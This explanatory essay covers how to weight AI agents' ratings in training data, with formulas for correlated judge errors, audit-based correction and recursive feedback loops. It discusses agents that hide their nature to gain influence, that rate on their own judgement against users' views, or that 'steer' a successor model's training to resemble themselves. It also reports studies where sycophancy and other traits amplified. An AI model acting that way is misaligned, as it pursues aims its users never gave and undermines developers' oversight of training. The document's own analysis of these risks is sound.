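Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion that the system works out from past ratings. The product f_u × f_n accounts for ratings that split along political lines, so i_n measures how helpful people find the note regardless of side. A note needs a high i_n to appear.

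Letting AI write notes under this system makes sense because a note makes a claim and usually links to a source, so readers can check it whoever wrote it. A rating contains nothing to check and is useful only as evidence of what a particular person thought.

If agents began to rate notes on their own judgement, they could defeat the scoring even if nobody intended to cheat. Suppose a left-wing and a right-wing contributor have rated notes by hand for a year, so the system places them at opposite ends of the scale. Both then let agents that run on the same model do the rating. The agents rate a note helpful for the same reason, and the system records agreement across the political divide, although both ratings came from one model. Enough pairs like this would raise i_n for the notes that model tends to rate helpful, including notes it wrote.

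Platforms should require that a person has read or heard a note and decided on its rating, whether that person or an agent submits it. A blanket ban on agents would block ratings from a blind contributor who listens to a note and tells an agent how to rate it. Those ratings should count, because the agent is only passing on the person's decision.

Even with human raters, an AI writer that learns from which notes people approve is learning from user feedback, as Meta's chatbot did, and may find wording that raters like more than it deserves. AI can also propose notes faster than volunteers can check them, which would tempt busy contributors to let their agents rate the notes.

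## How much weight an agent's signal should get

Ana might use one agent for travel, another for shopping and eight more that came with her phone and apps. If all ten rate the same chatbot, a site that counts agents separately gives her ten votes. The simplest protection is a cap per user, so that the signals from all of a person's agents on one question add up to at most one person's weight.

If a user's agents send k signals on the same question, a trainer can give each a weight of 1/k, so that together they count as one. Each of the thousand comments against the airport would then count for a thousandth. The cap should apply to each question separately, because someone who has stayed in forty hotels may have forty opinions. It should also apply only to opinions, because the hundred delivery reviews repeat a preference for punctuality that the user stated once but report on a hundred different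 parcels.

### What a cap requires and what it misses

A site can apply a per-user cap only if it knows which agents belong to the same user. A pseudonym for each account is enough when each person has one account, but stopping people who open many accounts requires a system of personhood credentials.

At least one such system is already in use. World, an identity network co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, offers AgentKit, which lets an agent prove that a unique person stands behind it (Unchained's *World Expands AgentKit*). Exa, a search service for AI agents, uses AgentKit to limit free use. Each verified person gets 100 free requests a month for each of two functions, shared among all of that person's agents, and Exa tracks use by an anonymous number (Exa's *What is AgentKit?*). A site could cap votes in the same way, but users would first have to pass a biometric check, according to Browserbase,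 which also supports AgentKit. Few people will do that to rate a chatbot. For most sites, a cap based on ordinary accounts is probably good enough, since it covers honest users and the site has to look for fake accounts anyway.

Neither version helps when a thousand users each have one agent and all the agents run on the same model. Every user stays within the cap, but if the agents rated the chatbot on their own judgement, the log holds a thousand near-copies of one model's opinion.

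### The effective number of signals

Suppose a trainer has one rating from each of n agents and wants to know what their users think. An agent's error is the difference between its rating and the one its user would have given. Part of that error is common to all the agents, because their models have the same habits, and the rest is particular to each agent. Let σ² be the variance of an agent's error. Let r be the correlation between two agents' errors, which in this simple setup is also the fraction of the variance that comes from the common part. Averaging the ratings shrinks the particular parts and leaves the common part as it was:

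variance of the average error = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

With m fully independent agents, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent signals:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 agents, a correlation of r = 0.05 gives m = 1,000/50.95, or about 20. A correlation of 0.3 gives 1,000/300.7, or about 3. Adding more agents hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r. Even a million agents with a correlation of 0.05 count as about 20.

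The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples of people who live near each other and so tend to give similar answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to models that chose the better of two answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to models that checked product labels for online shops.

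| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 out of 10 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 out of 21 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 out of 9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 out of 3 |

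The strongest models' errors are the most correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency across more than 350 older models, with more accurate models sharing more of their errors even when they came from different companies. On one set of exam questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

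All of these figures compare different models or prompts, but many delegated agents run on the same model. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had sixteen models predict how the public would answer survey questions. Averaging two runs of one model made its predictions only 1–3% more valuable, which implies a rough error correlation of about 0.94 to 0.98 between runs. At a correlation of 0.95, a thousand agents count as about 1.05 independent agents. Agents that have heard something from their users should count for more because they start from different information, but nobody seems to have measured how much more.

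Drawing on agents from several companies helps less than one might hope. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between the two. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not matter much. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept it is

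p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A trainer would often gain more from agents that make fewer mistakes than from agents with different makers. Using one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. If two models each accept 25% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept only from 13% to 11%, because both would accept 6% even if their errors were independent. In the study itself, joint mistakes fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another method they rose slightly.

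### Agreement is not error

The r in the formula is the correlation between errors. If a trainer calculates it from the ratings themselves, the formula will also discount real agreement.

Suppose a thousand guests tell their agents that a hotel's street is loud, and all thousand agents give the hotel one star for quiet. All thousand ratings should count, because the agents reported correctly and so they share no error. A trainer who treated similarity as a warning sign might wrongly count them as one. Now suppose a thousand agents give a chatbot five stars without asking anyone. These ratings look just as unanimous in the log. The trainer can tell the two cases apart only with other evidence, such as a record of what the users said or answers from some of the users themselves.

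Checking whether models disagree doesn't reveal the problem either. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models imitate survey respondents from twelve countries and compared their answers with real ones. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and comparing the models with each other could not detect that shared part. Bang and colleagues found that when their best model missed the true figure by more than five percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

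### From a discount to a weight

The effective number converts many agents into fewer independent agents, but an independent agent may still be a poor substitute for a person. Bang and colleagues compare models with people directly. They count a model as worth ten respondents, for example, if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as a poll of ten random people. Across 961 survey questions, the sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 people each, and the best combination of all sixteen was worth 25.

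If a trainer has answers from n people and a model whose prediction is worth r people's answers, the best estimate counts the prediction as r extra answers and is worth n + r. With 100 people and a model worth 23, the estimate is worth 123. If the trainer instead collects the same prediction from 10,000 agents and counts each agent as a person, the prediction far outweighs the people's answers, and the estimate is worth about 23. The trainer would have done better to ignore the agents and use only the 100 people's answers.

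The weight on an agent's signal doesn't have to be exact. Any weight up to twice the right value still gives a lower squared error than using people's signals alone, and a weight three times the right value gives an error at most 12.5% higher. A trainer can therefore use a rough estimate of the right weight, as long as it isn't wrong by a factor of a hundred.

These models were guessing the views of a whole population, so the numbers apply to agents that rate things on their own initiative. An agent that relays its user's verdict is worth far more. The numbers also vary a lot by subject and place. On surveys that covered Africa, Latin America and a broad range of countries, even the best model's guesses were worth only as much as answers from 13 to 17 people.

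### Correction by audit

A low weight limits the damage from a shared error but leaves the error in the data. To remove it, a trainer has to ask some of the users. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for this, with roots in older survey statistics. It takes the average of the machine's answers and corrects it by the average gap between people and machine in a smaller sample:

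corrected average = agents' average + average of (person's answer − agent's answer) in the audit

Suppose 100,000 agents report whether their users were satisfied with a chatbot, and the average is 0.80. The trainer picks 400 of these cases at random and asks the users. The users' average is 0.70, while their agents' average was 0.79. The agents in the sample overstated satisfaction by 0.09, so the corrected figure for all 100,000 is 0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71.

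Agents in the sample were slightly less positive than agents in general, 0.79 against 0.80, which suggests that the sample happened to include a few too many dissatisfied users. The correction allows for that, which the trainer would miss by simply using the 0.70 from the 400 people.

Using the audit to correct the agents' average can also narrow the margin of error. With 400 people alone, the 95% margin is about 4.5 percentage points. If agents and users disagree in 17% of audited cases, the corrected average has a margin of about 3.9 points. The uncorrected average of all 100,000 agents would have a margin of about a quarter of a point, but it would be about nine points too high.

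If agents and users disagree in 25% of cases, however, the margin grows to 4.8 points, which is worse than using people alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight λ on the machine's answers:

corrected average = λ × agents' average + average of (person's answer − λ × agent's answer) in the audit

Setting λ to 0 ignores the agents' answers, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, and a well-chosen λ never does worse than using people's answers alone. In the example with 25% disagreement, the best λ is about 0.4, which reduces the margin to 4.2 points. The audit therefore provides the weight as well as the correction, because agents' answers help more when they track their users' answers more closely.

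Agents' predictions usually reduce the number of human answers needed only modestly. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, show that combining predictions with n audited answers gives about the same precision as n/(1 − R²) human answers alone, where R² is the share of the differences between people that the predictions explain. An R² of 0.1 is equivalent to 11% more human answers, and an R² of 0.4 to 67% more. When they estimated averages for 83 questions from two large US surveys, predictions from conventional statistical models were equivalent to 7–12% more answers, and language models added less. Agents no better than the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested would add about 4%. For agents like these, the audit mainly removes bias, and nearly all the precision comes from the human answers.

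### How an audit can fail

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three main assumptions. The audited cases must come from the same population as the rest, the model making the predictions must not have trained on the audited answers, and the information used to make the predictions must be available for every case.

A trainer can choose users at random but can't make them reply. Suppose dissatisfied users are twice as likely to reply, and agents and users otherwise disagree as in the 17% example. Satisfaction in the replies would be about 0.54 among people and 0.71 among their agents, and the corrected figure would be 0.63 when it should be 0.71. Song and colleagues show that when people's decision to reply depends on what they would have said, even an analysis that uses only people's answers is biased. Paying people to reply, or asking them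 in the app right after the errand, would help more than any formula.

If the operator tunes its agents on the 400 audited answers and the trainer then measures the gap on the same 400 cases, the agents will look better than they are on other cases. The trainer should keep audit answers out of training and repeat the audit after each model update.

Delegated agents add two risks. If the trainer sends the audit question by email, Ana's agent may answer it, and the audit will then compare the agent with itself. If the question shows her the agent's five-star rating first, she may simply agree with it. The trainer should ask for her opinion before showing her the agent's, through a channel where she is likely to answer herself. The trainer can't replace this audit by asking users whether their agents represent them well. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 56% of people chose the agent that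 better matched their own decisions, a rate not distinguishable from guessing.

A site might also use an audit done elsewhere. Zerhoudi measured the models' bias on each question in seven countries and used it to correct predictions for five others, which reduced the average error from 19 percentage points to 13. A correction from elsewhere is therefore better than none, but a site whose users differ from the people in that audit should run its own audit.

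### Opinions and training examples

An audit corrects an average, which is enough to estimate how many users liked a chatbot. But a language model trains on individual examples, and a corrected average doesn't show which of them are wrong. A weight multiplies the adjustment an example makes to the model, so a weight of three has roughly the same effect as showing the model that example three times.

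Suppose 999 agents report that a hotel's front desk is open until midnight, because the hotel's website gives that time. One more agent phones the hotel and learns that the desk now closes at ten. Counting opinions would give that agent's report a thousandth of the weight, but as a training example it is worth more than all the others together. A trainer should give it extra weight because the agent phoned to check. Rarity alone wouldn't justify the extra weight, because hoaxes and mistakes are rare too, and in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues a hundred bad ratings among ten thousand were enough to change a model's choices.

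Many pipelines do the opposite and keep only examples on which several AI judges agree, which may drop the one correct exception. Hossain and colleagues designed a filter that discounts agreement between judges with similar errors. But when they used small sets of trusted examples to pick a method for each of eight fact-checking datasets, they chose plain majority voting every time. Kohli found that standard ways of reweighting judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when given the correct answers. Reweighting can't add information that the votes don't contain, so a trainer would usually do better to look for outside evidence such as the phone call.

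X's rules for Community Notes treat an AI's notes differently from its ratings. AI programs may write notes, but X says they will never rate them (TheWrap's *X Says AI Will Create, But Never Rate, Community Notes*), so an AI's rating has a weight of zero. Between September 2025 and March 2026, AI writers produced 7.4% of all notes, and people's ratings qualified those notes for display more than twice as often as notes by people, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). AI writers may have picked easier posts, but a rule that gave everything from an AI a low weight would have buried many notes that readers found useful.

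### The incentive to hide

If a site gives declared agents less weight, an agent that wants influence has a reason not to declare itself. Suppose a declared agent's vote counts for 0.3 and a person's counts for 1. The site detects an undeclared agent with probability q and discards its vote. Otherwise, it counts the vote as a person's. The undeclared agent's expected weight is therefore 1 − q, which is more than 0.3 if the site catches fewer than 70% of hidden agents. Sites probably catch far fewer than that, given how many agents browse as ordinary Chrome users.

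People respond to this kind of incentive in academic publishing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose help from a language model, and that disclosing it lowers readers' opinion of a manuscript by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The penalty can depend on what the author discloses. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers did not penalise papers for disclosing AI assistance, but some penalised them for disclosing that an agent had run the experiments, and all penalised them for disclosing that AI had done all the work.

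One response is to penalize people who hide their use of AI. Medium, a publishing platform, limits the reach and earnings of undisclosed AI-generated writing, according to *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026). *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models such penalties. In its model, a high penalty is best for the platform under some conditions. Under others, a penalty high enough to end hiding would also drive away valuable AI content, so the platform does better with a moderate penalty or none. Penalties also affect people whom a detector wrongly flags.

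A better reply is to reward honesty with more weight. The site could set weights by the degree of delegation, counting a rating in full if the user approved it, not at all if the agent made it up, and partially if the agent declared itself but gave no further information. Ana's agent would then get more weight by declaring itself and reporting that she approved the booking. Operators might label every rating "approved", but the site can test that with an audit too. If it asks 400 of an operator's users whether they approved a rating and 320 confirm it, the site can multiply the weight of that operator's "approved" ratings by 0.8.

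The incentive is also weaker for ordinary users than the arithmetic suggests. Ana doesn't know how much her clicks affect a recommendation system and has little reason to care. She has a much stronger reason to hide her agent if a site blocks it. Sellers and campaigners do care about influence and will hide their agents under almost any scheme, so for them, caps per user and fraud checks matter more than the weight given to declared agents.

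### People who depend on agents

Giving agents' signals a low weight does the most harm to people who can't easily browse without an agent. When the Ninth Circuit lifted the order against Perplexity's shopping agent, it wrote that such a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). A low training weight doesn't ban agents, but it does some of the same harm as excluding them from the data.

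Weights based on the degree of delegation answer much of this, because the blind traveller's own choice of hotel then counts in full.

People really do hand over some judgements to agents. If members of one group do this more than others, the group loses influence even under a rule that never mentions the group. The trainer can prevent this by scaling up the group's remaining signals until its total weight matches its share of users. For example, if a group makes up 4% of users but has only 2% of the total weight after the discounts, roughly doubling the weight of each of its signals restores its share. This makes the estimate noisier, because fewer real choices represent the whole group.

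The audit needs a similar adjustment. A random sample of 400 users will include about 16 members of a group that makes up 4% of users, so the margin of error for that group's satisfaction will be about 22 percentage points. A mistake that affects only this group could easily go unnoticed. If the trainer audits 400 members of the group separately, the margin falls to about 4.5 points. For this, the site needs to know who belongs to the group, and a disabled traveller may reasonably not want to say. The site could ask people to volunteer the information for the audit alone and keep it out of their profiles.

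### Who sets the weights

Whoever sets the weights influences whose preferences a model learns. A booking site with its own agent could give that agent's signals full weight and a rival's a tenth as much. It could describe the difference as quality control, and outsiders would have no way to check that claim.

A trainer that refuses to set weights is in effect using equal weights, which also favour somebody. If every agent signal is treated as a person's, influence goes to the users whose agents click most and to the company behind the most popular agent, which in October 2026 was Meta. Although no choice of weights is neutral, a trainer can choose weights that others are able to inspect.

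Audits help because they replace some of the trainer's discretion with measurement. If the site publishes its weights, its audit questions and the gap it found for each operator, a rival that scored badly can ask for a new audit or pay an independent firm to run one. The site should also apply the same test to its own agent. A poor result from thirty users may be bad luck, so the site could give small operators an average weight until it has enough answers.

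Measurement doesn't determine whose views the average should represent. A booking site that audits only guests who paid for a room will get an accurate figure for those guests. The site still has to decide whether to also count people who looked at forty hotels and booked nothing, and defend that decision.

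## How a model can shape its own later training

The weights a trainer chooses this year also affect the agents people will use next year. If a developer trains a new model on the reviews, clicks and ratings of Ana's agent, and the new model then runs her agent, the old model has influenced its replacement. This is recursive self-influence: a model's outputs or judgements enter the data that trains the same model or its successors. It can take three forms:

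- Copying: the model's outputs become training text. Ana's agent calls a breakfast room charming, a crawler copies the review, and the next model learns to write about charming breakfast rooms.
- Selection: the model's judgements favour outputs like its own. The agent gives five stars to a chatbot that writes the way it does, and training makes that style more common.
- Steering: the model chooses its outputs for their effect on a successor. The agent would be steering if it gave the five stars in order to make the next model resemble it.

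Copying and selection can happen even when every agent does exactly what its user asked, whereas an agent that steered its later training would pursue an aim its user never gave it.

### A simple model of the loop

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose one number describes how cheerful a chatbot is, and people on average want it to be h. In each round of training, a share a of the total weight comes from agent-made signals and the rest comes from people. The agents run on the current model, whose cheerfulness is x, and their signals favour x + d, where d is a constant extra push. If the new model matches the weighted average of its data, then

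new lean = (1 − a)h + a(x + d)

Over many rounds, the lean settles where the old and new values are equal:

final lean = h + ad/(1 − a)

With d = 2, and a model that starts at h, the results are:

| Agents' share of the weight (a) | Final excess over h | Rounds to get 90% of the way there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 45 |

When the agents' share a rises from 0.2 to 0.8, it quadruples, but the excess grows sixteenfold. This is because the excess is proportional to a/(1 − a), the ratio of the agents' weight to the people's, which rises from 1:4 to 4:1. Giving agents' signals less weight therefore helps a lot. If agents send 80% of the signals but each signal counts a tenth as much as a person's, the ratio falls from 4 to 0.4 and the excess from 8 to 0.8. An audit acts on d, the agents' push, so a correction that halves d also halves the excess.

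The loop can be slow. At a = 0.8, the excess is 1.6 after the first round, out of an eventual 8, so a developer who tests the model after one update will see a fifth of the full effect.

When there is no push (d = 0), human data shrinks an existing lean to a fraction a of its size each round. If there is no human data (a = 1), copying alone doesn't change the lean, but a push adds d to it every round, so it grows without limit.

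The mathematical model treats h, people's own position, as fixed, although people may get used to the way AI models write. If their position moves halfway from where it started towards the AI model's, the final excess doubles. The mathematical model also leaves out chance, other companies' AI models, and the possibility that the push weakens once a habit becomes absurd. Real training may not produce the weighted average it assumes.

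### Model collapse

Models trained only on earlier models' outputs can degrade through chance alone. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how such models gradually lose information about the original data. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. By late collapse, its outputs have little variety and bear little resemblance to the original data.

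In the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, by training it further on a smaller dataset of Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a continuation for every passage, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations.

Perplexity on real text measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next. The first model reached a perplexity of 34, which means it was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely next pieces of text. Training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

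Rare content disappears first because a batch of generated text is more likely to leave it out by chance. Riis (2026) points out in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that if a phrase makes up a fraction p of the words, the chance that a batch of M generated words omits it is roughly (1 − p)^M. A phrase that occurs once in 100,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 100,000 words, while a phrase ten times as common has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The rare phrase's share stays the same on average, because it is sometimes overrepresented by luck. But if the next model sees only that batch, a phrase that drops out can't come back. Biologists use the same mathematics for rare gene variants in small populations.

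Shumailov and colleagues warn that low-probability events often matter to marginalised groups. For example, remarks about step-free rooms are a tiny part of all hotel reviews, so a model trained on model-generated text would stop producing them long before it stopped describing common topics such as breakfast.

The headline result depends on throwing the original data away. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. That version also made twice as many passes over the data, so the two aren't perfectly comparable, but later research supports the finding. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) summarises several studies in which the error stayed bounded when developers kept the old data and added synthetic data to it.

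In one of those results, the bound is π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. Roughly, when each generation adds a batch of the same size, the nth batch is 1/n of the accumulated data and contributes about 1/n² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6. If each batch replaces the previous one, every generation contributes 1 and the total keeps growing.

Developers of language models seem to keep their old data. Vu and colleagues reviewed published accounts of the Llama, GPT and Phi models and found that new versions reused earlier datasets and added newer web text, although companies have disclosed little since 2023. Total collapse is therefore unlikely for these models. A booking site that trains its recommendations only on last month's clicks is at greater risk, especially if agents make most of the clicks. Keeping a sample of older human sessions could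 be an inexpensive safeguard.

Checking synthetic data before reusing it can also change the outcome, depending on what the check selects for. Riis works this out for simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. If people publish whatever looks typical, the text drifts towards a state in which looking further back than a few words doesn't help predict the next one. If they select for a quality that typical-sounding text can lack, such as correctness, richer structure can survive indefinitely. Large language models are far more complicated, and Riis doesn't claim that they follow the same equations.

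The theory fits the difference between filtering bug reports and filtering hotel reviews. For a bug report, a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code rewards correctness. Hotel reviews have no such test, and a quality filter that scores how much each one reads like a good review mostly rewards typical ones. In a demonstration on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, Riis kept only continuations that the model could extend by several more words. The text stayed familiar for longer but became more repetitive.

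Even a good check can remove useful training data. If it keeps only working fixes, later models learn what a finished fix looks like but see few of the failed attempts that led to it. A trainer who wants a model to learn debugging should keep some of those attempts, labeled as failures.

### Whether a trait grows

A developer may worry less about lost variety than about one bad trait getting stronger each year. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this directly. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They studied seven traits:

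- "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone
- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- sycophancy
- hopelessness
- misanthropy
- pessimism about Nvidia's shares
- misalignment, which included advice such as putting a whole bonus into one start-up

For each trait, the first model was trained on a small set of examples showing that trait. Each model then produced training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first model's.

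| What the models trained on | Where each round started | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | The original model | Traits mostly faded or stayed level |
| Free-form documents | The original model | 12 amplifications in 270 trials |
| Preference pairs | The previous round's model | Traits grew across a wide range of settings |
| Preference pairs | The original model | Mostly no growth |

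In the chat experiments, amplification was rare and fragile. The "lucky" trait grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40. With 26 examples at the start, it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. Roe and colleagues tried to reproduce the growth ten times from the same first model with different random choices, but it never recurred. One case of amplified sycophancy recurred in five of ten repeats. Neither result recurred when they also retrained the first model.

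More data made traits more stable but didn't make them grow. In some runs, the "bliss" trait lasted for 20 rounds at about the same strength. That makes runaway growth less of a worry, but it also means that training on a model's outputs can pass on a bad trait without weakening it.

The document experiments most closely resemble agents' posts entering pretraining. They covered only bliss, misalignment and the Nvidia trait, in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The 12 cases, about 4% of 270, held up better than the chat cases under some changes of settings, though most changes still made the trait fade. In one set of runs, both bliss and misalignment grew when each round used 30 documents, but not when it used 50.

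When a trait did grow in the chat and document experiments, the model's output usually degraded badly. One model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis. A developer would notice such damage before releasing the model.

The results differed with preference training, in which Roe and colleagues used DPO in each round to favor the latest model's answers over the original model's. When each round continued from the previous model, the lucky and bliss traits grew each time, in some runs to an extreme. The answers mostly remained coherent, although in some cases the sentences became very short. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow. The one exception combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and there the trait stopped growing after the second round.

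The illustrative model helps explain the difference. Training on chat answers or documents is copying without human data and with almost no push, so a trait stays level or fades because the copying is imperfect. Each round of continued preference training pushes the model away from the original, and nothing pulls it back. Restarting prevents these pushes from adding up.

These results don't rule out growth from copying. Roe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-2 became more politically biased as it trained on its own political articles. Roe and colleagues' datasets were tiny by commercial standards, and their 15-point threshold would miss slow changes, such as a trait that gained two points a round and was only 12 points higher after six rounds. But they started with strong traits and used no human data after the start, which should have made growth easier than it would be in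 practice.

### What this means for agents' ratings

The preference experiment assumes that raters always favour the newest model. People often won't, because they get tired of flattery, and their complaints lead to corrections in the model. An agent that runs on the newest model fits the assumption much better, because many models rate their own answers higher than other models rate those answers.

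The agent also changes when the model does. If an update makes the model more cheerful, the agent that runs on it may start to rate more cheerful answers highest, which pushes the next update in the same direction. A person who finds the chatbot too cheerful in March will probably still find it too cheerful in June. In the illustrative model, people supply the h that stops the loop from drifting, while an agent that rates on its own judgement supplies only x + d.

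Roe and colleagues did not use agents as raters, so this is an inference from their result. A researcher could easily test it by repeating the continued training with ratings from an agent running on the latest model, and mixing in different shares of human ratings to find the share at which growth stops.

Until then, a developer that updates a live chatbot on user feedback has good reason to leave out ratings that come from agents on the same model. It can also limit how many updates build on one another, then retrain an earlier model on the feedback collected so far. Retraining is expensive and delays improvements that users want, so few companies will do it after every update. A cheaper precaution is to compare each new version with a fixed early version as well as with the last one. Ten small changes that each look harmless will then show up as one large change. Roe and colleagues suggest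 tracking undesirable traits that people tend to rate highly, such as exaggerated positivity.

### Loops that need no training

Text written by an agent's own model can also influence the agent the next time it searches the web. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulated this. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers a question using documents that a search has found.

In one study, researchers started with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. A model answered the question ten times from those pages. The researchers then had a model expand an answer into an online article, added the article to the sources, and repeated the process. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time.

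One of Druck and Smith's questions was about the best streamers on Twitch, a video site. At first, the ten answers listed different sets of people. After five rounds, all ten listed the same people, including one who had appeared in only half of the original answers. When Druck and Smith ran the question again, the answers settled on different streamers. Which streamers the answers agreed on was therefore partly luck, although a reader who saw ten identical answers might take them for well-established fact.

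Repeating the question without adding the model's own articles caused no collapse. The models also cited their own articles more often than other sources of similar quality, which suggests that they selected their own articles as well as copying from them.

The simulations exaggerate how fast the process runs. They added no new pages written by people, and in two of the three versions the model's articles went straight into its sources without having to rank in a search. Druck and Smith also work for Graphite, which has a commercial stake in AI search. Still, if many agents research Lisbon hotels and post what they find, later agents will read some of those posts and may repeat them. A record of which pages an agent read before it wrote would help a trainer tell repetition from independent evidence.

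### When several models learn from one another

The web contains text from many companies' models, so a model rarely learns only from its own predecessors. Vu and colleagues studied this with three copies of OPT-350m, another small model from Meta. They fine-tuned each copy on its own private set of questions, two on science and one on school arithmetic. Over 15 rounds, all three models added text to a common pool, and each then trained on a mix of the pool, its private data and public books.

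Without the pool, each model was weaker on the others' subjects. In one comparison, a model's loss on another model's task was about 3, while the specialist's was about 2 (lower is better). When half the training data came from the pool, the gap closed. The model had never seen the specialist's private data, so it must have learned the subject from text the specialist generated. But the models' performance on each task also became more similar, and errors tended to grow when all the training data came from the pool.

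Vu and colleagues derive the same pattern from a linear theory that is related to the illustrative model but more elaborate. In their theory, a small or moderate share of generated data can improve every model, because each learns something that was only in another model's training data, but a very large share makes the models worse.

Agents could spread knowledge in the same way. If Ana tells her agent that the street is loud, the review can carry that fact to models from companies she has never dealt with. But models that have learned from one another will probably share more errors, which makes a count of agents' opinions less informative. If the correlation between agents' errors rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the opinions of any number of agents are worth at most two independent opinions, down from about three.

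Developers might try to control such loops by having people choose which outputs to reuse. Earlier theory found that when a single model learns from its own outputs, this selection gradually moves the model towards what people prefer. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that the method can fail when two models exchange data.

In an invented example, people select a chatbot's most helpful answers for its next round of training. This adds 1 point of helpfulness but removes 1 point of detail, because the answers people like are shorter. A second model trains on those answers, and its outputs come back into the chatbot's training data. After this round trip, each missing point of detail lowers the chatbot's detail and helpfulness by 0.6 points each. The loss of detail settles at 2.5 points, since 1 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.5. Helpfulness then changes by 1 − 0.6 ×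 2.5 = −0.5 points, so the chatbot becomes less helpful even though people selected for helpfulness in every round.

Zhang and colleagues also get −0.5 in a worked example, but with their numbers, repeating the loop makes the changes grow without limit, so the models would never reach that value. The chatbot example does settle, which shows that the effect is possible.

They also found the same effect in an experiment with two image generators. One was meant to suit people who like warm colours, and the other people who like cool colours. Each trained on 8,000 images a round, half of them real and half generated. A formula selected the generated images in place of human users. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the warm model's data. This made its pictures warmer when at most 30% of the generated images in its data came from the cool model, but less warm when the share was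 larger.

In the theory, enough real data brings the two models to a stable state, and their distance from models trained only on real data is at most proportional to the share of synthetic data. But stability didn't guarantee a good result, since the image generators backfired with about half of their data real. The effect also isn't universal. A small model that summarised articles and another that paraphrased short texts trained only on each other's outputs, and their scores on their own tasks hardly changed.

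A developer that pays people to pick good answers should check where those answers came from. If many came from a rival's chatbot, or from agents that rewrote the developer's own drafts, having people pick more answers may not help. The developer can find out by testing the finished model with its own users, since the number of approved examples won't show whether the model improved.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

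Some traits may pass between models through data that has nothing to do with those traits, which could make them harder for a trainer to spot than cheerful prose in reviews. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original finding, published by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "cat" more often than before.

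If models easily passed on their traits through training data, agents' clicks could carry those traits too. Kim and Choi found a small effect of this kind in ratings when the rater was a copy of the model being trained.

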